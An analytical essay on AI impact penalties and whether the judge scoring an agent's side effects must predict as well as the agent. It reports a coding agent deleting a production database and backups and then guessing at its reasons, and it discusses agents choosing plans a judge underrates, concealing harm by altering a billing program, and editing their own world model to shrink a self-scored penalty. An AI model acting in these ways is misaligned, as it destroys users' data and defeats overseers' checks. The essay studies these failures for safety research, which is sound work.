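# Whether judging an AI agent's impact requires predicting as well as the agent does

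## How an impact penalty works and where prediction enters

An impact measure is a number representing how much an AI agent's action changes the world. An agent is any program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a cleaning robot or a language model with access to a company's servers. Designers use the measure as an impact penalty by subtracting it from the agent's reward for its task. If two plans do the task equally well, the one that disturbs less of everything else then scores higher.

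Computing the penalty requires a forecast of what the action will do. This report calls whatever makes that forecast the judge, whether it is a person, a program, another model or the agent itself. Critics of impact penalties claim that the judge must predict consequences as well as the agent does. If this parity claim is right, people cannot check the penalty on an agent that predicts better than they do.

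### Why penalise impact at all

In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot could also short electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every such harm. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent optimising it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

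A general penalty on change would cover bad effects that nobody listed. The encyclopedia-style entry *Low impact* gives the example of an agent whose task is to paint all cars pink. The agent could do this with ordinary paint, or with self-replicating nanomachines that keep replicating after the last car is painted. The hope is that "have few side effects" has a simple core that a system can learn, whereas every item on a list of bad effects depends on human values.

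Present-day agents supply less exotic cases. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports what happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took the production database and its backups with it, in nine seconds. When the founder asked for an explanation, the model produced one in which it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. (A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence about what went on inside it, and the founder put more of the blame on a cloud service that allowed such a deletion without confirmation.)

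Smaller side effects are common. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, agents made unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59.33% of cases and altered surrounding context they should have preserved in up to 21.5%, while still appearing to complete their tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, includes an agent that uploads a code repository but leaks a secret access key along with it. These results show that the problem is real, but not that a penalty would solve it. The PocketOS case gives a reason to doubt that it would, since a penalty computed from a wrong guess would have been small.

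### The formula

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the agent's whole objective as

U = u − μR

where u is the utility of the task (paperclips made, spam filtered), R is the penalty for impact, and μ is a weight that sets how much impact matters relative to the task. They want u to have an upper bound that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty, and R to have none. Otherwise the agent could pay for an enormous impact with an enormous gain on the task. Later authors change the letters and keep the structure.

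The weight μ is hard to choose, and the choice depends on someone's forecast of the agent's effects. The obvious procedure is to start with a μ so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer might take a million steps through the do-nothing range, then jump over the safe range into dangerous behaviour on the next step. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that the agent may know of long-term effects that the people tuning it do not foresee, so they may believe they are still in the safe range when they have left it.

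### Baseline, measure and prediction model

Naiff and Goel split the problem of defining R into three parts: a baseline, a measure of difference and a prediction model.

The baseline is the situation with which the judge compares the result of an action. The simplest candidate is the state of the world when the agent started, which can be recorded and doesn't need to be forecast. But the world also changes by itself and through other people's actions, so an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state gains by resisting those changes too. Most proposals therefore use a world in which the agent does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the agent was never successfully switched on. To give that event a definite probability, they imagine sending the start-up signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting the signal.

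Other proposals use the world in which the agent stops acting from now on. Both versions have known defects. An agent compared with a world where it never acted may try to undo its own past actions, even when undoing them does harm. Stopping now can also be harmful, since a self-driving car that does nothing halfway round a bend will crash. For the parity claim, it matters more that nobody observes the do-nothing world once the agent has acted, so that world has to be forecast before the action or reconstructed after it.

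The measure says how far apart two worlds are. At the level of atoms every action rearranges everything, so Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world by a very long list of coarser variables, millions or billions of them: the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds that agree on the whole list count as the same. Write X for the event that the agent is on, ¬X for the event that it is off, and V_w for the values that the variables take in a world w. One version of the penalty is then

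R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

or, in words, the largest shift that the agent's being on makes to the probability of any combination of values. Nobody has to go out and measure the variables. They enter only as things to have probabilities about, and both terms inside the bars are forecasts, one of the world with the agent acting and one of the world without it. Other measures count the states or goals that an action puts out of reach, and these also need a model of what leads to what.

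Choosing which variables to measure involves value judgments. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI that finds its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison.

The remaining component is the prediction model, or world model, which predicts what will follow from an action. Naiff and Goel write that the system uses this model to compute both the baseline and the deviation from it, and that the model is always imperfect because no agent has access to the true laws by which the world moves from one state to the next. Delayed effects require more prediction. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a baseline that branches off just before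 the latest action misses these effects unless the measure also includes future effects. One way to include them is to run possible continuations, called rollouts, in a simulator or a model of the environment.

Some invented numbers show how much hangs on this part. Suppose an agent like the one at PocketOS carried a penalty with a single variable, whether the production data survives. Let fixing the mismatch by deletion be worth u = 1, let asking a person be worth 0.8 because it is slower, and let μ = 10. If the world model gives a 1% chance that the deletion destroys production data, against 0% for doing nothing, then R = 0.01 and U = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Deletion beats asking. If the model has the scope of the deletion right, then R = 1 and U = 1 − 10 = −9. The baseline, the measure and the weight are identical in the two calculations. (Who computes R is a further question; in Armstrong and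 Levinstein's proposal the agent does it.)

### Foreseeable and chaotic effects

No judge could count everything an action leads to, and Armstrong and Levinstein argue that it should not try. They count only the changes a predictor could expect in advance. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed who holds office, but it should not count as high impact, because many other small things could have swung an election that close. Before the vote, the probability that Alice wins is about the same with or without the breakfast, so R stays near zero.

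If the agent has a model of this voter good enough to know how apricots affect him, serving them becomes a way of choosing the winner, and the agent's own forecast assigns the breakfast a large impact. A judge without the model still computes a figure near zero. Whether an effect is foreseeable therefore depends on who is predicting it. Armstrong and Levinstein treat an AI's limits as helpful because the two probabilities lie closer together when the AI cannot predict a variable precisely, which separates small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. That works when the judge and the agent share one set of forecasts. When the judge is the weaker predictor, the same closeness can hide effects that the agent intends, which supports the parity claim.

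*Low impact* raises the worry that this approach confuses what can be predicted about the world with the world itself. It might, for example, permit releasing a poison as long as no one knows who will be hurt. Coarse variables partly address this, because a predictor that can't identify the victims can still forecast more deaths. But they don't help if the predictor believes the poison is harmless.

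Better prediction can also lead an agent to do nothing, because an agent that foresees the detailed consequences of everything may find that every action carries a heavy penalty. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities averaged over all outside disturbances, instead of comparing one simulated future with another, though they knew of no concrete method that did so. They do not want to make the agent a worse predictor, because it avoids side effects by predicting consequences. They also conclude that an agent with very accurate forecasts needs "an accompanying intelligent impact regularizer" (the regularizer is the penalty term), but they do not specify how intelligent it must be, or about what.

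### Predicting the agent and predicting the action

Doubts about judging a more capable agent often run two forecasts together: what the agent will do, and what a disclosed action would cause.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses chess to make the classic argument about predicting an agent's behaviour. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers therefore gave up the ability to foresee its exact moves when they built it, although they could still expect it to steer towards winning. A judge who sees the proposed move before the agent makes it does not have to predict the move, but an impact penalty still needs a forecast of the move's consequences.

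Disclosure does not make the consequences obvious, though. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of a person from the 10th century who has the exact blueprint of an air conditioner. This person would have to learn how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor before expecting the machine to cool a house. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes both difficulties together and exempts very narrow domains such as tic-tac-toe, where people already know perfect play.

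The judge can fully separate predicting consequences from predicting the agent only when the agent discloses a whole plan. If the agent discloses a single step, the consequences depend on what it does next. Some methods assume in the rollout that the agent takes its step and then stays inactive, but Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that jumps in such a rollout has no chance to prepare its landing. They prefer a rollout that follows something like the agent's current policy, its rule for choosing actions. The judge must then either run a copy of that policy or predict it.

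### Three readings of the parity claim

The parity claim can mean at least three things, and the arguments for and against it turn on which one is meant.

*Parity on everything* requires the judge to predict everything as well as the agent does. It is the most demanding reading and the hardest to justify, because a judge can assess a plan's impact just as well even if it is worse than the agent at predicting things the plan will never affect.

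*Parity on the variables that matter* requires the judge to predict as well as the agent only for the variables that the measure tracks. How much easier this is than matching the agent on every variable depends on how the agent's actions affect the tracked ones. Room temperature is an ordinary variable that a 10th-century judge would include, but predicting it from the blueprint requires physics that the judge doesn't know.

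*A reliable upper bound* requires much less. It is a score that may be too high but is never too low by more than a stated margin. If R(a) is the impact of action a as the agent could foresee it, the judge's score S(a) must satisfy S(a) ≥ R(a) − ε for every action the agent might propose, where ε is the margin. Naiff and Goel suggest this could be enough, because overrating an action's impact sacrifices some usefulness while underrating it sacrifices safety, so a designer knows which way to err. Known laws can supply such bounds even if the judge predicts less well than the agent. For example, *Strong uncontainability* cites reasons to think that no agent, however clever, can turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. The 10th-century judge could also have scored the blueprint safely by giving every unfamiliar machine a high number, though the house would then have stayed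 hot.

A bound can also be reliable but too loose to be useful. If every action, including inaction, gets the maximum score, the penalty is a constant and doesn't affect the comparison between plans. The agent then behaves as if it had no penalty, as *Low impact* describes. If only inaction scores below the maximum, a large enough μ stops the agent from acting at all, and a smaller μ lets it act with no preference for lower-impact plans. A usable bound has to be tight enough to distinguish ordinary pink paint from paint that replicates, and it is an open question how much predictive ability that takes.

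### Scoring, verifying and auditing

Three tasks call for prediction, and they need not fall to the same judge.

To score an action before the agent takes it, the judge must forecast what the world will be like with the action and without it. A verifier checks one such score, either by repeating the forecasts, which takes about as much skill as making them, or by following the reasons behind the score, which may take less skill.

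An auditor checks that the system producing the scores is reliable, and can use hindsight to do so. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that scoring guides written before a task often leave out unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, and that catching them takes a separate pass over the record of what the agent did. Whoever makes that pass can recognise the extra item without having foreseen it. An auditor can likewise compare old scores with what later happened. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examines safeguards that forecast the consequences of a language-model agent's actions before the agent takes them, and finds the forecasts unreliable for safety-critical risks, especially over longer horizons.

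Checking a plan's impact afterward is too late to prevent harm such as a deleted database. Relying on an audit also means predicting that the scorer will judge the next plan as well as it judged earlier ones, and that prediction is least reliable when the next plan is unlike any in the record.

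## The case that the judge must foresee as much as the agent

The argument for the parity claim is that an action's impact lies in its consequences, so a judge has to forecast them to score the action. The agent chooses among plans by the consequences it foresees. If it predicts better than the judge, these include some that the judge misses. Those add nothing to the penalty, so the penalty fails to restrain the agent wherever it knows more than the judge.

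The argument applies even if the agent doesn't want to cause damage or hide it, but only if the judge adds up the effects it can name and counts the rest as zero. A more cautious judge might give a high impact score to deleting any file whose purpose it doesn't know. The argument also doesn't establish how much better the agent predicts than the judge, or on which subjects.

### A disk-space example

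Suppose the company tells its agent to free disk space, and the agent has two plans. Plan A deletes temporary files. Plan B frees more space by deleting an old archive, but the billing program reads that archive every quarter. The agent knows this because it has seen the billing code. The numbers are invented, and the scores follow U = u − μR with μ = 1.

| Plan | Task value u | True impact R | True score | Impact according to a one-step judge | Resulting score |
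|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete temporary files | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| B: delete the archive | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Plan A scores 5 and plan B scores 1 when the true values are used. The one-step judge predicts the server's state just after each deletion. It finds some files gone but every program still running, so it gives both plans an impact of 1. B then scores 8 to A's 5, so the agent chooses B, and the next quarterly billing run fails.

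The agent didn't have to look for the judge's blind spot, because B won simply by freeing more space. An agent that had never seen the billing code would have picked B on the same scores, so a judge and an agent who are equally ignorant do no better. The better-informed agent's extra knowledge does nothing to protect the archive, since the judge's number is the only term in its objective that stands for side effects. (An agent that compares thousands of plans will also tend to land on ones that the judge underrates, because those score well.)

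No weight μ on impact makes the agent choose A. The judge gives both plans the same impact, so increasing μ lowers both scores equally and B stays 3 points ahead. Once μ passes 9, doing nothing, which scores 0, beats both plans.

A vague suspicion changes this. Let p be the probability that the judge gives to some program still needing the archive, and let the judge score B at its expected impact, 1 + 7p. Plan A then wins when

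6 − μ > 9 − μ(1 + 7p), or p > 3/(7μ).

At μ = 1, the penalty selects the right plan only if the judge's probability p that something needs the archive is at least 43%. At μ = 5, where A still beats doing nothing, 9% is enough, even if the agent is certain about the billing run. The judge only has to rank the plans correctly, which takes much less than matching the agent's forecast. But if p is zero because the judge's world model doesn't include programs that read old files, no value of μ will make the penalty select the right plan.

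A suspicious judge can block low-impact plans. Plan C, for example, deletes a different archive that nothing reads, with u = 9 and a true impact of 1. At μ = 5 its true score is 4, well above A's 1. A judge who can't tell the two archives apart and puts p at 10% for both gives C a score of 0.5, so the agent deletes temporary files instead. To allow C while stopping B, the judge has to learn how the archives differ, which the agent already knows.

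Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised the one-step problem in a comment on *Worrying about the Vase*, a 2018 proposal to penalise every change to an object unless the change is on an approved list. He pointed out that if the penalty covers only immediate effects, the agent isn't penalised if all the vases fall over and break after it has finished. He did not think that looking further ahead would be enough, because an agent penalised for long-term effects might try to stop anything from changing. It might also cure a patient of a fatal disease and then kill the patient, because a living patient would go on to have effects that aren't on the approved list. More foresight would therefore fix the disk-space judge, but someone would still have to decide which foreseen effects to penalise.

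Alex Turner, who designs impact measures, listed reasons for pessimism about them in 2019. One was that a measure may miss impactful actions if whoever computes it can't predict "at near human level". This is weak evidence, because he gave himself five minutes for the list and included points that he only thought a reasonable critic might raise. His claim also differs from the claim that the judge must predict as well as the agent, because his threshold is fixed and doesn't rise as the agent improves. In the disk-space case, a judge with an ordinary administrator's grasp of the billing system meets Turner's standard, however clever the agent is.

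### What a more capable agent changes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the fullest case for expecting problems to grow as an AI becomes more capable. In *Low impact* he grants the designer a measure of distance between any two outcomes that works in every model of the world the AI might adopt. The penalty on a policy is then proportional to the expected distance between its outcome and the outcome of doing nothing. He still expects the penalty to break down as the agent improves, for several reasons.

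A more capable agent has more options, including ways of keeping its measured impact low that its designers will never have imagined and so never checked. One of these may have the lowest measured impact of all the agent's options.

A stronger system also foresees different impacts. A weak system might model some actions as affecting some things, while a stronger one models every action as affecting everything. The stronger system may also begin to consider extremely improbable scenarios with enormous stakes. Yudkowsky recalls a penalty proposed on a whiteboard, of the form X/Y, where Y could come close to zero in some imaginable universes. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of vast penalties. A designer who tested the agent while it was too limited to think of such universes would not have noticed the problem.

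The measure can also miss some effects. If the best plan for the task has a high impact, adding a penalty may lead the agent to choose a similar plan whose impact the measure doesn't count. An agent that cures cancer might hold the yearly number of deaths constant by other means, which keeps the world statistically close to the one where it did nothing. A capable enough agent might edit people's brains so that they don't notice what it has changed. A smaller-scale example on the company's server would be an agent that deletes the archive and alters the billing program so that it reports no errors.

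The first two reasons support the parity claim fairly directly, since a judge can't score an option properly without some idea of what it leads to. But some of the gaps in the definition would remain even with perfect prediction. *Low impact* describes one that Stuart Armstrong found. Two AIs share a task, and each would take over the whole of it if the other stopped. Each correctly reasons that the world would look much the same if it did nothing, so it computes an impact close to zero, even though together they may change a great deal. A judge who foresaw everything the two AIs foresee, and applied the same formula to each, would pass both. Parity would therefore not be enough to make such a penalty safe, and this case needs a better baseline.

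### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the ten checkers

In a comment on *Low impact*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued for using a learned predictor that errs on the side of caution as the judge. Yudkowsky answered him point by point.

Christiano called the page's rival approach, training an AI on a list of bad effects, a straw alternative. He proposed an agent that avoids changing a variable if it predicts that a person, when asked, would call the change problematic. People would then only have to give the agent information it can use to predict human judgments, rather than write out the prohibitions. An agent that predicts these judgments poorly need not be dangerous. It would be unsure about many variables, and if it handled that uncertainty sensibly, it would leave them alone too.

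Christiano's central example is a learner that can't learn the concept "important change", which depends on human values, but can learn "big change". It can still treat a big change as possibly important. If 1% of big changes are important, it should predict at least as well as a rule that gives each big change a 1% chance of being important. He concluded that an agent using this learner well should do at least as well as one that people had first taught a measure of impact. He also preferred learning because it had a better record than working things out by hand and fitted existing systems, and because he doubted that low impact would ever have a clean theoretical definition.

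Christiano also raised the hard case himself, in which a weak agent that proposes dumb plans gives way to a smarter one that proposes cleverer plans and might make them look low-impact. This was the change of circumstances he mainly had in mind. He asked whether Yudkowsky worried that a hand-specified measure would handle such a change better than a learned one, or that a learner might drop the cautious strategy for another that works well in simple environments but generalises worse.

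Yudkowsky first clarified that he had not meant an explicit list. He worried that the process of teaching the whole category of things to avoid would fail. In response to the suggestion that an unsure agent can fall back on caution, he gave the example of ten human checkers, each able to do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day without getting sloppy. The system might notice the catastrophic act at some level, but give it a probability of catastrophe that puts it 1000th in line for checking. He argued that the act would then slip through if the AI was allowed to do anything at all. He expected any procedure strict enough to catch the disasters to raise a huge number of false alarms, because the AI would lack "the information and cognitive capacity required to tell the difference".

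Ten checkers at that rate manage 40 detailed and 400 quick checks a day, so they reach the 1000th item on the third day. That delay is tolerable if the agent makes one plan and waits, but if it produces a fresh list every day, the checkers never reach the 1000th item. At Christiano's illustrative rate of 1%, four or five of the 440 big changes they check in a day would matter, and the rest would be false alarms.

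The backlog comes from a bad ranking. *Low impact* suggests that even if nobody can define which side effects are acceptable, a safe impact measure could sort a plan's effects by size and show the operators which ones to ask about. If the sort is good, the catastrophe is near the top and ten checkers are enough. The exchange comes closest to the parity claim here, because Yudkowsky traces the false alarms to what the flagging system doesn't know. But the system needs to be able to tell disasters from harmless changes, and he doesn't argue that this takes as much foresight as the agent has.

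Yudkowsky also doubted that designers of a real, limited AI would want to make it intelligent enough to handle all the learning without their help. And if low impact has a simple core, people who understood that core could be more confident about what would happen the next time the AI's options expanded. A system trained only to flag dangerous things might have learned a peculiar generalisation. It could then fail on an odd case, as an image classifier can be fooled by the right pattern of static, and the agent's planning would push towards such cases because the agent is trying to avoid a penalty.

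Christiano's argument still holds for a judge that can foresee consequences but doesn't know what people value, because that judge can use the size of a change in place of its importance. But the judge has to foresee a change before it can call the change big. To the one-step judge in the disk-space example, deleting the archive looks no bigger than deleting temporary files, so a rule of caution about big changes would allow both. A judge that had learned to count any deletion of an archive as a big change would flag plan B, but it would also flag plan C.

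Today's language models have made Christiano's half of the problem easier, because they can usually predict that people would mind losing billing records. The agent at PocketOS seems instead to have misjudged how far the deletion would reach.

Yudkowsky's reply does not rule out Christiano's proposal for weak agents with simple plans, which would raise few enough false alarms for people to review. But his own alternative is incomplete, because even if people found the simple core of low impact and wrote it down, something would still have to forecast whether a particular action, such as deleting an archive, has a low impact in that sense. Both consider a clever plan built to look harmless the difficult case, but they disagree about whether a learned judge or an explicit definition would handle it better. Neither claims that the judge must predict as well as the agent. Yudkowsky's hope for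 a definition that people understand, and that constrains an AI more capable than they are, even suggests that the judge need not.

### Two theorems about regulators

People who write about overseeing AI agents sometimes look for firmer support in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a scheme for governing AI agents inside companies, lists two results under limits on human oversight. They are the law of requisite variety, due to the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, and the good regulator theorem, which Ashby proved with Roger Conant. If either result required a regulator to predict as well as the system it regulates, the parity claim would follow from mathematics.

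Loose statements of Ashby's law do sound like this. In *Complexity Control* (2024) the law is that a governor has to be about as complex as whatever it governs. The law itself is about numbers of possible states and responses. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) gives it as an inequality,

V(E′) ≥ V(E) − V(R),

where V, the variety, is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states, E is the system before regulation, E′ is the outcome after it, and R is the regulator. Suppose a machine can go wrong in eight ways and its operator has two responses. In base-2 logarithms, V(E) = 3 and V(R) = 1, so at least 2 bits of variety remain, which is four different outcomes. An operator who wants the same outcome every time needs eight responses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives a homelier case, a heating system too weak to warm a room during a blizzard.

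Now replace the operator with a judge who can only permit or refuse, and let the agent propose any of eight plans. The inequality seems to promise at least four outcomes again. But if the judge refuses, nothing happens, whichever plan it was. One response has reduced eight possibilities to a single outcome, and the remaining variety is zero. The inequality fails here because it presupposes that, under any one response, different disturbances still lead to different outcomes. Refusal breaks that condition, provided that it really stops the agent and that the world is all right when the agent does nothing. (A self-driving car halfway round a bend doesn't meet the second proviso.)

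A judge that refuses everything is safe but useless. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), which applies Ashby's work to language models that grade other models' output, adds a separate requirement that the judge be able to tell apart situations that deserve different verdicts. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* distinguishes intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do given how it makes decisions. If the disk-space judge had a veto, it could refuse plan B, but it wouldn't, because it sees no difference between B and A. Ashby's law concerns effective variety, so this judge does fall short by the law's standard. But it misses only one distinction between two plans, and the law does not specify how much prediction is needed to draw it.

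*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also measures what happens when a judge sees only part of what it should check. The paper's measure for the whole feedback loop was −0.120 when the judge saw none of an instruction's constraints, +0.042 when it saw 63% of them, and +0.048 when it saw them all. Most of the gain came well before the judge had complete information. However, the experiment varied what the judge was told to look for, and an impact judge may know exactly what to look for, such as failed billing runs, and still not foresee one.

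*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses the law to argue that a single audit can't be the only oversight of a fleet of agents, because the audit happens once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. The paper describes this as "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". The same caution applies to the parity claim, because it compares the accuracy of two predictors and the inequality has no term for accuracy.

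The good regulator theorem sounds more promising because it is about models. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider events S in a system and events R in its regulator, which together determine an outcome Z. They call regulation successful when it minimizes the entropy of Z, a measure of how scattered the outcomes are. They prove that the simplest regulator that achieves this follows a mapping h from S to R, so it always responds to a given event in the system in the same way.

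The proof starts by supposing that an optimal regulator sometimes answers the same event s with two responses that lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in the direction that makes the outcome probabilities more unequal, would lower the entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal. Every response an optimal regulator gives to s must therefore lead to the same outcome, and a designer can keep one of them and discard the rest. The result is a function from events to responses, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

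That is much less than a world model. Conant and Ashby note that other regulators may do equally well without being models, though they would be needlessly complex. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude that Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper doesn't strictly show what its title claims. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

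A judge who always refuses passes Conant and Ashby's test. Its mapping sends every plan to "refuse", the outcome never varies, and the entropy is zero. Its model of the agent has one entry. The test is also blind to whether the outcome is a good one: a regulator that made sure the billing run failed every quarter would have an entropy of zero too. (The paper mentions a different criterion, staying within a set of good outcomes, but the proof uses entropy.)

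One passage in the 1970 paper does support foresight. A regulator that waits for an error before correcting it can never remove all variation, whereas one that senses the cause can in principle be perfect. In the paper's example, a cow is standing in an icy draught, and its nervous system detects the cold at the skin and responds before its blood temperature drops. That is a reason to judge plans before the agent carries them out, but it doesn't require the judge to know as much as the agent, since the cow can respond early without forecasting the weather.

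Virgo and colleagues replace the theorem with one of their own. They call a regulator good if there is a set of acceptable joint states that it and its environment never leave once they are in it. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them on what it senses. This theorem applies more widely than the original, but the model it guarantees may be trivial. For example, if the world stays acceptable while the agent is idle, a judge who always refuses can be interpreted as having one unchanging belief, that the world is in an acceptable state.

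Both theorems therefore apply to a judge who permits or refuses plans, and a judge who predicts nothing can satisfy both. Prediction becomes necessary when the judge must also be useful. A rule that lets the agent delete only from the temporary files folder permits plan A and refuses plan B, and enforcing it requires no forecast of the billing run. But the rule also refuses plan C, which deletes an archive that nothing reads. Neither theorem quantifies how much the judge must learn about billing before it can safely permit plan C.

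## Letting the agent score its own impact

In the disk-space example, the agent knows which archive the billing program reads. One reply to the parity claim is to have the agent use this knowledge to forecast the consequences of its own plans and compute its own penalty. The judge then predicts as well as the agent because they are the same system. With the true impacts and μ = 1, plan A (delete temporary files) scores 5, plan B (delete the archive that billing needs) scores 1, and plan C (delete the archive that nothing reads) scores 8. The agent chooses C, and no second system has to learn about billing.

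Letting the agent score its own impact means accepting the parity claim and losing some oversight. People who couldn't have forecast the failed billing run can't check the agent's impact score for it either. They have to trust that the agent's forecasts are accurate and that its objective uses them.

### The probability module P′

In the early proposals, the agent scored its own impact. Armstrong and Levinstein state that the AI itself calculates the impact penalty R in U = u − μR, using its own probability module, P′. P′ is an estimator with limited time and computing power, while P stands for an ideal reasoner without those limits. In their version with billions of variables, the designers supply the list of variables and the AI estimates R as well as it can.

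Another of their versions measures how much the expected value of each utility function in a large set depends on whether the AI was on. They suggest letting the AI, or some other superintelligence, select functions that probably include what people care about. If the AI selected them, it would help decide what counts as impact as well as forecast it.

Armstrong and Levinstein regard their objective as relatively transparent to people, since the task u can be simple and the purpose of R is clear. The formula is transparent, but the value of R for a particular plan is calculated from P′, and knowing the formula doesn't help anyone tell whether 0.01 was the right number.

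### Undetectability

One of their measures requires the agent to do more than match itself. If no record remains of someone who lived in 19th-century London, that person probably had very little impact. By analogy, they treat an AI as having low impact if a later observer couldn't tell whether anyone had ever switched it on.

To make this precise, let b be the background information about the world before the AI starts, and let g be an event in some slice of the future, perhaps 50 years on. As before, X means that the AI is on. The first version of the penalty is

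R = E′( |P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)| )

where E′ is the average according to P′. The bars contain the forecasts of the unbounded reasoner P, which the agent doesn't have. It has to estimate how far those forecasts would differ.

In the election breakfast example, suppose P′ assigns a 5% chance that the apricots swing the vote to Alice, a 5% chance that they swing it to Bob, and a 90% chance that they make no difference. The ordinary measure gives zero, because by the agent's own forecasts Alice is equally likely to win with or without the apricots. Now suppose the agent believes that P could predict the result with certainty in every case. In the 10% of cases where the apricots matter, they would change P's probability for Alice from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The expected difference is therefore 0.1, so the measure now penalizes the agent for an effect that it suspects but can't trace.

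This holds generally if P′ treats P as an expert and sets its own probabilities to the average of what it expects P to conclude. An average of absolute differences is never smaller than the absolute difference of the averages, so the undetectability penalty is at least as strict as one based on P′ alone. That strictness is welcome when an agent vaguely suspects a billing problem, but not in the case of the apricots, which are the kind of accident that Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to excuse.

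They recognise a related problem, which is that an unbounded reasoner who could see the whole slice of the future might always detect the AI, however little it did. Their second version therefore measures how much evidence P would need. P receives a random proportion ρ of the data in the slice, and R is the smallest ρ at which P′ expects the data to favour one hypothesis over the other by a ratio of more than ten. An AI that has reorganised the world leaves traces everywhere, so a small sample gives it away. An AI that changed one record in a billion might stay hidden until P had seen most of them. (As written, this number falls as impact rises, so a designer would have to put something like 1 − ρ into the formula for U.)

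In both versions, a limited reasoner must estimate what an unlimited one would conclude, which is more than the parity claim requires. Armstrong and Levinstein assume that P′ can reflect well enough to do this, but they don't give a procedure. Any agent can produce an estimate, just as a weak chess player can guess how often a grandmaster would call a position won. But if the estimate is poor, the penalty is no safer than one computed from poor forecasts of the world.

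### Deliberate impact and accidents

Turner's proposal, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. In a 2018 discussion of the proposal, he argued that an agent able to construct a high-impact plan on purpose must already have a model rich enough to predict its consequences, so he saw no serious risk that the penalty would miss them. To address the danger from agents with poor models, he suggested keeping them away from opportunities for really high impact.

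The argument works well when the impact is a means to the agent's goal. An agent that plans to take over a company's servers because more computing power would help with its task must foresee having the servers, since its plan relies on that. But impact can also be a by-product. To choose plan B, the agent only needs to know that deleting the archive frees space. The failed billing run contributes nothing to the plan, so an agent that has never heard of the billing run can make the same plan.

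Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, conceded part of this but still worried that even an agent with a good model would probably make at least one error if it ran for long enough. He also listed unplanned events, such as an earthquake, a fault in the agent's own machinery, or an unlikely consequence of something it did. After such an event, an agent that compares each new action with doing nothing from now on has no reason to repair the damage, because the damaged world is now its baseline.

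Filan compared this with robots that learn to walk by imitating people. A small mistake puts the robot in a position that those people were rarely in, where it imitates them less well and so makes a bigger mistake. He claimed only that Turner's penalty preserves errors, not that it amplifies them in this way, but he wanted a method that reduces them.

Turner thought the agent should leave the damage alone. If its model was too poor to predict that people would object, its repairs would rely on the same poor model, so it would do better to stop and let people shut it down and clean up. Filan agreed when the model is at fault. But he pointed out that people may take a while to step in if they don't understand what has happened, and that an unlikely outcome can occur even when the model gave it the right probability.

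Turner also said that an agent's failure to anticipate what it doesn't know is a real problem, but not one that low impact is meant to solve. How well self-scoring answers the parity claim depends largely on whether one accepts this division. Turner's argument is strong if the penalty only has to stop an agent from seizing power on purpose, but the agent's own forecast is a weak safeguard if the penalty also has to protect production databases from mistakes. At PocketOS, a self-scoring judge would have predicted exactly as well as the agent, and the penalty would still have been based on the agent's wrong guess. The agent also held credentials that could delete production data, the kind of opportunity Turner wanted to keep from agents with poor models.

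### Changing the forecast instead of the plan

An agent that computes its own impact penalty can lower it by choosing a plan with less impact or by changing the forecast used to calculate it. Armstrong and Levinstein raise the second possibility when they ask what would happen if the AI modified itself and changed P′.

The answer depends on which forecasts the objective refers to. Setting plan C aside, suppose that in a plan D the agent first edits its world model so that it no longer connects the archive with billing, and then deletes the archive. Suppose also that the edit affects nothing else. If the agent scores plan D with its current model, R = 8 and the plan gets 9 − 8 = 1, which is less than plan A's 5. If the objective refers to whatever number the module will produce after the edit, R = 1 and plan D gets 9 − 1 = 8, which is more than plan A's 5, so the agent has a reason to make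 its own model less accurate.

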